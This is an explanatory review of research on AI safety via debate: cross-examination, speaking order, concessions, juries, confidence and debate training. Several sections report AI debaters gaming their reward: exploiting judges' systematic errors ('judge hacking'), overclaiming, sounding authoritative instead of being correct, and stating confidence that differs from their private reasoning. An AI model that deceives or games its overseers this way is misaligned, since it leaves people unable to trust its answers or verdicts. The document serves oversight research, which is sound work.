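In theory, cross-examination also lets judges settle more disputes by debate. Debaters can locate an error in a long calculation by repeatedly halving it, which requires one of them to state the result at each midpoint. If that result is too long for the judge to read, a dishonest debater can give a vague summary that fits many different results, and the honest debater can't tell which half to attack. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate for any single digit of any intermediate result. Asking the same question several times exposes inconsistent answers. If the answers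 are consistent, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the whole calculation, and halving works again.

Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. The argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of the same model. A commenter objected that two copies working on opposite sides might spend their effort on different things. Someone suggested in reply that the copies also share their internal computations.

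Developers can copy an AI debater by restarting it from an earlier point, but human debaters need a substitute. Barnes and colleagues suggest two, one of which lets a debater who gets a surprising answer send the debate back to the round in question. The opponent then states what the claim meant, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

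The other substitute uses teams of two, whose second members leave the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team, because it suggests that Bob's answer has changed to suit the later argument. The researchers hadn't tested this version. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should make an accusation even if it suspects nothing. This would be true even if a wrong guess lost the debate.

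Cross-examination could hurt honest debaters too. A questioner may put the same question to about ten copies of a debater and show the judge only the most useful answer. If each copy of an honest debater has a 10% chance of answering carelessly, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will do so (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Barnes and colleagues worry more about what would happen in training. A dishonest debater does best if its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent can't predict them. These conditions conflict because the opponent is also a copy. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move but can't communicate secretly. They think such a game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle.

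The researchers say that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures. They then ran into the obfuscated arguments described earlier. Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem, because a debater can commit to every detail of an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

Letting the judge ask the questions may help less than letting the opponent ask them. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questioning in preliminary experiments with AI debaters and found no significant effect on accuracy. The opponent often knows which term hides the problem, but a weak judge may not.

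### What to infer when nobody objects

When a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each objection if the debaters had argued it out. Judges were also to assume that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was wrong, because debaters cede for tactical reasons. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning. The dishonest debater gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so it raises one with a 15% chance. If the honest debater challenges the objection, its chance of winning falls to 85%. If it cedes a minor point, its chance might fall only to 88%. It therefore cedes, and the judge assumes that an objection with a 15% chance of success was probably valid.

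Changing the instruction wouldn't fully solve this problem. How much a debater loses by ceding depends on what the judge infers from it, and what the judge should infer depends on when debaters choose to cede.

*How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) asks what judges should do, and Christiano gave a more general answer. If no time remains, the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters have said. If time remains and nobody has challenged anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended its statements.

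On this view, an opponent's silence is stronger evidence for a claim when more turns remain. An opponent who stays silent with ten turns left has passed up a ten-turn attack, whereas one with a single turn left may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to explain it in time. The inference also requires debaters who can tell when a challenge would succeed, which is unlikely early in training. Even when a skilled debater stays silent, the judge can infer only that it didn't expect to gain much by objecting.

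Concessions may disappear during training. In 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a generator solved mathematics problems and a critic responded. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even though its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Its reward was higher the more often the judge rejected the solution, so it never gained by conceding. Once a critic objects to everything, the judge can infer nothing from the fact that it objects and has to assess the objection itself. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but this worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse.

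### The advantage of speaking last

If debaters speak in sequence, the second can answer the first's final argument, but the first cannot reply. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Four AI models debated 145 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

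The second speaker won more than half of the sequential debates in all six pairings of models. Each pairing had 290 debates, so chance alone would give the second speaker 145 wins, plus or minus 17. The second speaker won far more than that in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Another explanation is possible, however. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and models often switched to the described judge's side. The actual judge had no instructions to hold those opinions, so first speakers may have ended up with the less convincing side more often. The side mattered because about 86% of the verdicts on a given question favoured the same side, whichever model argued for it. Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model speaking first, but that model also chose its side after reading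 such a description.

These questions had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether speaking order affects accuracy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. Both findings could be right. Suppose an honest debater wins 80% of debates when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If the order is random, judges are right 70% of the time. They might also be right 70% of the time when both sides speak at once, so the two formats would be equally accurate even though speaking second raises the honest debater's win rate by 20 percentage points.

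Debaters can make bolder claims when they know that nobody will reply. Choosing the speaking order at random removes the unfairness, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests treating a large effect from speaking last as a warning sign that the debate isn't tracking the truth. Suppose the answer is a number, and the judge ends up at 0.4 if one debater speaks last and at 0.6 if the other does. In the paper's model, debaters can do equally well on average with any answer from 0.4 to 0.6. Wherever the true answer lies, at least one of these answers is wrong by 0.1 or more.

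A developer could run this test without knowing any correct answers, by repeating debates with the speaking order reversed. But passing wouldn't prove much, because a judge who always believes the longer argument would also give the same verdict in either order.

Barnes and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, partly because they were concerned about speaking order, and Carro and colleagues did the same in 2026 because of their earlier result. But the judge still has to read one argument before the other. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, AI judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under other protocols. Showing the judge both orders reduced the variation but left the average preference unchanged. Carro and colleagues therefore used each debate twice in their 2026 study, with the order of the arguments swapped.

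### Making a case or only attacking one

Barnes and colleagues wanted both debaters to make a case, but more recent experiments often have one side propose an answer and the other only respond to it. The coding and logic debates by Elasky and colleagues worked this way, and the proposer and critic wrote their speeches at the same time.

Removing the rebuttals didn't measurably change the judges' performance. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening position. A developer using similar untrained models could therefore save money by collecting one answer and one critique, then asking for a verdict. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals become useful when debaters train against each other.

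Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters in 2026. In the basic version, the generator gave a solution and the critic spoke last. A longer version let the generator reply. Preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge found no advantage in the extra turn. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. When the generator could reply, this judge's verdicts remained more reliable during training and the generator's solutions were more accurate. The solutions were nearly as accurate as those produced with the ordinary judge and no reply.

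This suggests that a weak judge needs to hear an answer to the critic. But the reply both lengthened the debate and gave the critic's opponent the last word, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Adding a fourth turn for the critic would have separated the two effects.

Neither experiment addresses the concern that led Barnes and colleagues to have both sides make a case, which is that a critic who can only attack has to argue within the framework the proposer chose. The experiments used mathematics and coding problems, where a solution is wrong if it gives the wrong result, however the debaters describe the problem. Many other questions depend on what to count or compare, so the choice of framework matters more. The evidence that being confined to the proposer's framework hurts honest debaters is weak, since Barnes and colleagues observed it in their own debates but didn't measure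 it.

### Rules from American policy debate

Training can also teach critics to save their strongest objection for the last turn, when nobody can answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, responds to experiments in which this happened. Its author, a former high school debater, proposes borrowing rules from American policy debate that prevent it.

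A policy debate has two teams of two. The affirmative team argues for a proposal, and the negative team argues against it. In the high school version, the round has two stages:

- The teams alternate four constructive speeches of eight minutes each, in which they set out their arguments. The affirmative team goes first. After each speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes.
- The teams then alternate four rebuttals of five minutes each. They may develop or answer existing arguments but can't introduce new ones. The negative team goes first, so the affirmative team has the last word.

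The speaking order changes between the stages, so the negative team gives two speeches in a row, and the affirmative team then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument. This partly offsets the affirmative team's advantage of speaking last. The affirmative team also has the burden of proof.

Cross-examination in policy debate has some of the same benefits as questioning an earlier copy of a debater. It comes straight after a speech, so the speaker has to explain an ambiguous phrase before hearing the opponent's attack. But it takes up the judge's time, and the speaker may guess from the question what the attack will be.

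The post also suggests giving AI debaters a fixed amount of private reasoning, like the preparation time that teammates share in policy debate. It adds that different models could specialise in different speeches, and that developers could repeat a debate with the sides swapped to see whether the result depends on which model argues for which answer.

#### Absurd winning arguments

The most serious objection in the comments is that these rules haven't kept policy debate sensible. David Africa, a former competitive debater, replied that we can learn more from such formats about how debate fails than about how to make it work. Debaters talk very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. Ethan Elasky, who also debated competitively and led the coding and logic experiments described above, added that teams in the most competitive formats often don't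 debate the announced topic at all. The post's author agreed that the arguments in policy debate are "ridiculous" but thought this was to be expected in a game and that the rules were still worth studying.

Some of this absurdity probably comes from conventions that AI debate doesn't have to copy. A developer could adopt the order of speeches, for example, without the rule that unanswered arguments stand. The pressure to win would be harder to avoid. Over several decades, students found ways to exploit their judges, and a model in training can practice in far more debates than any student.

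Elasky also objected that policy debate requires each side to set out its whole case at the start. That rules out arguments too large to write out and restricts debate to a smaller class of problems called MA, roughly those with written proofs that a judge could verify using random checks. Elasky accepted that early uses of debate might take this form anyway. Africa worried that separate roles could make debate harder to analyse and weaken the benefits of training one model against itself.

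Elasky noted that having both sides speak at once wouldn't solve the problem of last-minute objections, because each could still save a surprise for the final turn. Elasky described two other remedies. One is a stricter version of the policy-debate rule, in which every argument must appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. The other, from Barnes and Christiano's earlier work, lets either debater give up a little reward in exchange for another round. If both want the extra round, one of them is chosen at random to give up the reward.

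Suppose a debater scores 1 for winning and loses 0.05 for each extra round it requests. A false objection in the last turn cuts an honest debater's chance of winning from 80% to 40%. If a reply would restore it to 80%, requesting a round raises the debater's expected score by 0.40, before the 0.05 deduction. A debater with no good reply has less reason to request one. This rule seems better than a ban on new arguments, because the judge doesn't have to tell a new argument from a reply to an old one. It also lets an honest debater raise a flaw it notices late. But debates could run long if both sides kept requesting rounds, and the judge's time would still limit them.

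The post's author suggested comparing the policy-debate format with a simpler protocol. The comparison would have to involve training, because untrained critics may not have learned to hold anything back. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals between untrained models made no difference.

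## Whether judges reward confidence over evidence

Rules about turns and concessions don't stop a debater from sounding surer than its evidence allows. Whether this helps it win depends on four things that are easy to confuse:

- the debater's stated confidence, which is how sure it sounds;
- its credence, which is how likely it thinks its claim is;
- the strength of its evidence, which is how far the facts it presents should move a careful judge;
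- the judge's confidence after the debate.

Suppose a debater says that a bridge will certainly last fifty years, although it privately puts the chance at only 60% because it knows about a crack it hasn't mentioned. The test results it quotes should move a careful judge from 50% to 70%. If the judge ends at 90%, the evidence accounts for 20 points of the increase, and something else, perhaps the debater's tone, accounts for the other 20. An experiment that records only the winner can't separate these two effects.

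If both debaters exaggerate, the effects may cancel out. An honest debater is at greater risk of losing when it says "probably" because the evidence supports no more than that, while its opponent claims to be certain.

### When it makes sense to trust a confident speaker

The "confidence heuristic" is psychologists' term for treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable if people sound surer when they are right. Suppose a colleague sounds certain 90% of the time when right and 30% of the time when wrong. If you thought a claim was 50% likely, hearing the colleague assert it with certainty should raise your estimate to 75% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). But debaters who want to win will sound certain whichever answer they defend, so their certainty shouldn't change the judge's estimate.

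Outside debates, bluffing is risky because people who are certain and wrong lose trust. Suppose a judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. If 95% of a careful debater's confident claims are true, but only 50% of a bluffer's are, then a confident claim from this debater is 72.5% likely to be true. If the opponent proves one such claim false, the probability that the debater is a bluffer rises to 91%, because a bluffer is ten times as likely to make that error (50% against 5%). The debater's next confident claim is then only 54% likely to be true. If the debater had said it was 60% sure, the error would have been much weaker evidence of bluffing, because even a careful debater is wrong on about 40% of such claims.

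This penalty works only if the opponent can find the false claim and has room to expose it, and if the judge then distrusts the debater's other confident claims. A debater can avoid the penalty by being careful about facts the judge can check and overconfident about everything else. It can also try to make the judge suspect its opponent instead. In some of the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and the judge chose the wrong answer.

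### Debaters' bets on winning

AI debaters are poor at estimating how well they are doing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models held 60 debates on six policy proposals. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. In three additional versions of the experiment, each model debated a copy of itself.

| Average bet (%) | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
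|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies that knew their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%. An average closing bet of 83.3% is therefore about 33 points too high, whoever won. This calculation doesn't rely on the experiment's AI judges, which often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts.

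In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets above 75%. Each model bet before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so both could have had some reason to bet high in a single debate, and the paper slightly overstates the conflict by calling it a logical impossibility. But the bets were poorly calibrated overall, because well-calibrated bets would average 50% over many debates and these did not. The bets also rose after the models had read their opponents' arguments, when on average they should have stayed level.

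A debater's bet reflects how likely it thinks it is to win, which can differ from how likely it thinks its claim is to be true. A debater that thinks its claim is false might still have good reason to bet 80% on winning if the judge is gullible. The motions in this experiment were policy proposals with no agreed correct answer, so the bets don't show that the models believed their own side.

The experiment didn't test whether debaters with higher bets won more often, so it doesn't show that judges reward confidence either. Its results matter more for rules that rely on a debater's judgement about when to concede, challenge or ask for another round. A debater that wrongly estimates its chance of winning at 83% has little reason to do any of these. Prompting the models to consider why they might lose made their bets rise less over the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

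Bets also differed from the models' private reasoning. Somewhat less than half of the private explanations included a numerical estimate. Among those that did, the estimate and the bet disagreed in 9.4% of cases when different models debated, and in 20.4% when copies of the same model could see each other's bets. In most of the latter mismatches, the bet was higher than the estimate. Some models' explanations described betting high as a deliberate strategy. The confidence debaters state openly may therefore reflect how they want to appear instead of what they think.

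### Persuasive debaters and verified quotations

The main early evidence that persuasion can help judges reach the truth comes from Khan and colleagues. They made debaters more persuasive without telling them or their judges which answers were correct. A debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Some debaters also revised their drafts in response to criticism. Applying these methods to four models produced 20 debaters of varying skill.

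The researchers held a tournament between the debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. They also rated each debater separately for defending correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between those two ratings measured how much easier it was to argue for the truth.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters. In debates between copies of the same model, judges were also more accurate when the model was more persuasive. But in consultancy, where no opponent replies, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because added skill helped them more when they defended the wrong answer. Whether persuasive skill helps or misleads judges therefore seems to depend on whether an equally skilled opponent can reply.

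The judges could not read the stories, but a program checked the debaters' quotations against the text and marked the genuine ones, and judges were told to trust only those. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters invented more. Being more persuasive in this experiment therefore partly meant presenting better evidence.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by having AI judges read quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own words helped the dishonest side, and the quotations limited that advantage. Michael and colleagues did not make this comparison in their human debates.

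The result therefore supports only the conclusion that persuasive debaters can make judges more accurate when the judges can recognise genuine evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who couldn't read the original text would have no way to tell.

Two other features of the experiment probably favoured the honest side. The models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even though the researchers chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted the instructions to reduce this. The researchers also picked the best of 16 or 32 drafts instead of training the debaters on their wins. Picking among drafts finds only tricks that the model already tends to produce, whereas training could teach it new ones.

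### How sure judges become

Human judges in these debates gave useful confidence ratings. For debates where the judge asked no questions, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence. This left 65% of the verdicts, of which 94% were correct. The judges were underconfident overall, though the scale stopped at 95%, so a judge who was always right would still have looked slightly underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts. It sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and in some of these cases its confidence was above 98%.

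People who already have opinions on a subject are harder to calibrate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims, such as that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They stated their confidence before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. The table groups sessions by the judge's initial confidence in their answer.

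| Initial confidence | Final accuracy: debate, consultancy (%) | Right answers that became wrong: debate, consultancy (%) | Wrong answers that became right: debate, consultancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 76.7, 56.4 | 11.8, 40.7 | 61.5, 53.6 |
| 40–70 | 66.7, 56.3 | 20.2, 35.6 | 50.0, 46.5 |
| 70–100 | 70.7, 63.4 | 13.1, 26.7 | 33.3, 41.9 |

Debate's main advantage was that fewer people abandoned a correct answer. Among people who were confident and wrong, a third changed their minds after debate, compared with 41.9% after consultancy, although this difference could be due to chance.

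In the consultancy sessions, where the consultant had no opponent, judges often switched to the answer the consultant argued for, and more often when that answer was true. When the consultant argued for a true answer and the judge had started with the false one, 74.7% of judges switched. When the consultant argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the true one, 50.7% switched.

Debate also produced a better average Brier score, 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy, but this was only slightly better than the 0.25 judges would get by always saying 50%. Since 70.1% of their verdicts after debate were right, judges would have scored about 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) by stating 70% confidence every time, so varying their confidence seems to have made the score worse. This is hard to interpret, though, because the scale let judges choose "true" and then give that answer a confidence of 20%,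 which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two options.

Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, most of all when they were more than 80% sure. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, average confidence rose by 9.9 points with debate and 20.0 points with consultancy.

A judge's confidence is an even worse guide to accuracy when a debater deliberately exploits the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied 297 people who judged debates containing such manipulation. Judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of choosing the side the manipulation favoured, though the effect was only just statistically significant. Judges who knew the bias by name were no better at resisting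 it.

If a debater can make judges both wrong and confident, using only the most confident verdicts won't remove those errors. This is a serious problem for the method, which worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories and moderately well in Carro and colleagues' debates about science.

### Separating tone from truth and skill

None of these experiments isolates the effect of sounding certain. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes an experiment designed to come closer. One model gives a short, neutral explanation of the correct answer, another writes a confident, emotive argument for a wrong one, and a third decides which is factually correct. Both sides have the same word limit, which ranges from 30 to 300 words, and the answers appear in random order. This controls for length and order, which can also sway an AI judge.

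However, the correct answer is always argued in the neutral tone and the wrong one in the emotive tone. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the cause may be the tone, the invented facts in the argument, or a question that would have confused the judge anyway. The experiment can show that AI judges fall for confident falsehoods, but not how much the confidence contributes to their mistakes.

A better test would keep the facts and quotations fixed and rewrite each argument in two tones, one certain and one cautious. Judges would then see all four combinations:

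| | Wrong answer sounds cautious | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer sounds cautious | Neither side gains from tone | Tone favours the wrong answer |
| Correct answer sounds certain | Tone favours the correct answer | Neither side gains from tone |

Suppose judges were 75% accurate when both debaters had the same tone, 85% when only the correct one sounded certain and 65% when only the wrong one did. Tone would then raise or lower accuracy by about ten points. A protocol could remove this effect by making both debaters sound equally certain, but judges would lose any useful information in the debaters' caution. The confidence heuristic, trusting whoever sounds more certain, is reasonable when judges trust debaters less after a confident error. Repeating the test after an opponent had exposed such an error would show whether they do.

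A debater's beliefs may also affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models debated moral and opinion questions and were more persuasive when they defended views they already held. If this is also true of factual questions, honest debaters have a small advantage when the models know the right answer and a disadvantage when the models share a misconception. But the judge was another AI model whose own opinions influenced its verdicts, so the debaters may have seemed more persuasive because the judge already shared their beliefs, not because they argued better.

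#### When the better debater is wrong

Differences in skill can outweigh the advantage of defending the truth. In Khan and colleagues' rating system, win rates depend on the gap between the honest debater's rating for correct answers and the dishonest debater's rating for incorrect ones. Suppose a weak debater is rated 50 for correct answers, and a strong one is rated 250 for correct answers and 150 for incorrect ones. The strong debater is much better at defending correct answers, but it still wins 64% of debates in which it defends the incorrect answer against the weak one.

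Researchers usually have copies of the same model debate each other, so that a stronger dishonest debater also faces a stronger opponent. This may explain why *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that, in debate, deceptive models did no better as their general ability increased, while more capable overseers did better. The result is encouraging, but it depends on both debaters really trying to beat each other and on neither side's case being easier to argue for reasons unrelated to its truth.

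A judge as skilled as the debaters can still miss a good argument. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, sided with the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and the judges' errors had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that made its answer look right. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued badly in two more, the judge made a logical error in one, and the last couldn't be settled without outside information. Kenton and colleagues picked only debates where the judge was wrong, so these counts don't measure how often judges err.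 They do suggest that an overconfident tone is only one way to win with the wrong answer, and perhaps not the most important.

### Errors that judges share

Debaters can't plan around a judge's random errors, so these are less dangerous than systematic ones. In a 2026 paper on recursive debate, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk, as Carro and colleagues report. They call the problem judge hacking.

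Recursion makes a judge's errors matter more because the verdict depends on one small claim at the end of the debate, and the dishonest debater helps choose that claim. If a judge is right about 99% of claims and the dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 independent ones, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the debater can tell which one, it can win by steering the debate there. The judge's accuracy on the claims a dishonest debater can reach therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

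*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists likely sources of human error, including limited attention, flawed reasoning, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes debate as a shortcut through a much larger procedure that would be too large to run in full, in which humans answer the small questions at the end of each branch. The larger procedure also specifies things like whether these people hear counterarguments and what training they receive. If it gives the wrong answer because people make the same mistake at many branches, a debate that follows it perfectly will also give the wrong answer.

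#### Why a jury needs diversity

Adding judges doesn't help if they share the same error, because a larger jury is more likely to decide as most of the public would. Suppose 60% of people believe a false claim. A single judge chosen at random is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

A diverse jury helps if different groups make different mistakes. Say a misleading argument fools 80% of economists but only 30% of engineers and 30% of doctors. If jurors vote independently, three economists would reach the wrong majority verdict 90% of the time, compared with 43% for a jury with one person from each profession. But a dishonest debater who knows the jury is mixed will look for an argument that fools two of the three professions, so a mixed jury is a good defence only if such arguments are rare or hard to find.

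AI models may be too alike for this to work well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated within juries of the same model, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On one collection of judging tasks, the figure was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

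*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.68, they are worth 1.4. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

*SLMJury* (2026) had a similar result with small language models judging whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. The strongest judges made most of the same mistakes, so a second or third opinion rarely corrected the first. Both results suggest using several companies' models isn't enough to make a jury diverse.

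Repeated votes from one model can still remove random errors. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by about four points. Most of this gain came with three votes, and adding more made no difference. Majority voting slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy, where the judge's errors were presumably more systematic.

#### Whether jurors should talk

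Carro and colleagues tested diversity more directly by having panels of AI judges discuss a debate before reaching a final verdict. The judges were again told to start with certain beliefs, some true and some false. In diverse panels of seven judges, which used five models and a range of personal profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

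The copies that judged in panels of three tended to follow the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree raised the minority's rate to 53.8% and lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. So a majority can win without better evidence because other judges defer to it.

In these three-copy panels, lone judges who started with the true belief gave in more often than those who started with the false one, even though they were more confident on average. The pattern reversed in the diverse panels, where lone judges with the false belief gave in more often, but this reversal was statistically significant only for panels of seven.

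The diverse panels had both different models and different personal profiles, so it isn't clear which made discussion useful. Carro and colleagues also didn't test independent voting in these panels. In panels of copies, voting is safer because it avoids the pressure to conform, and their human results also suggest that voting is safer. Their debaters had to defend fixed statements, so the study didn't test whether a panel can withstand debaters who search for claims that would fool it, as a jury in a recursive debate would have to.

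## What debaters learn when winning is the reward

Training can teach debaters to exploit a judge's errors even if neither sets out to look for them. Suppose a model uses a trick in one answer out of a thousand, and the judge accepts 95% of the wrong answers that contain it but only 40% of other wrong answers. A researcher who tests 200 debates has an 82% chance of never seeing the trick (0.999²⁰⁰), so the format will probably look sound. A training run of 50,000 attempts would contain about 50 examples. These earn more reward on average, so training makes the model use the trick more often, which gives later training more examples to reinforce.

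### Where training can reward overclaiming

In 2026 Kenton and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems with the following loop:

1. Proposal: the model, playing a debater called Alice, writes a solution.
2. Critique: the same model, playing Bob, reads the solution and responds to it.
3. Verdict: a weaker model, which stays the same throughout training, reads both texts and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
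4. Reward: Alice receives the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob receives the rest. If six of the eight votes accept it, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Training then makes the responses that earned more reward more likely.

Suppose Alice writes two versions of the same wrong solution. In the first she admits she assumed a step without proving it, and in the second she calls the step a standard result. With no critic, the judge accepts the first version in three votes out of eight and the second in six, so training reinforces the false claim. If a critic, Bob, points out that no such result exists, the judge might accept the first version in two votes and the second in one, so training would reinforce the admission.

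Bob risks less by overclaiming, because Alice has no turn to answer him and only the judge can punish him. If he calls a small gap in the solution a fatal error and wins two more votes, training reinforces the exaggeration. A rebuttal turn would let Alice expose the exaggeration, but she would then have the last word and could exaggerate too.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. They would deploy only the model that writes Alice's first answer, but Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so habits that training reinforces in Bob might carry over to the deployed system. The study measured the accuracy of Alice's answers and didn't test for this.

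### An early success with reading questions

Khan and colleagues had made debaters more persuasive by picking among drafts, without training them. For the 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had adjusted to be better calibrated, using earlier human verdicts.

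Training raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself than when the initial model did. Training also made consultants more persuasive, raising their win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The consultants' methods also worked less well on a different judge, which suggests they had learned what convinced one particular model.

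Rebuttal had little to do with the improvement. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 77% with debate and 75% with double consultancy, where neither side replies to the other. An opponent may have helped mainly by making unsupported claims look weak in comparison, so that training reinforced them less.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in a hard American school competition and hid no evidence from the judge. They compared their loop with a simpler one in which the judge reads Alice's solution and nobody criticises it. The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison.

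Without a critic, Alice's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned tactics unrelated to mathematics, such as sounding authoritative. The most common tactic appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge hadn't changed, but it checked the solutions less thoroughly, and its written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

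With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. An invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, illustrates why this is more informative than the reward:

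| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alice has learned to exploit the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Bob has learned to exploit the judge | 20 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Judge hacking lowers the correlation no matter which debater does it. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily without a critic and lasted much longer with one.

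Some of this difference may have come from slower learning. The debate runs updated the model in steps a quarter of the size, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because both roles seem to have stopped improving consistently by about 40% of the way through, judging by contests between earlier and later versions, and accuracy still didn't collapse afterwards.

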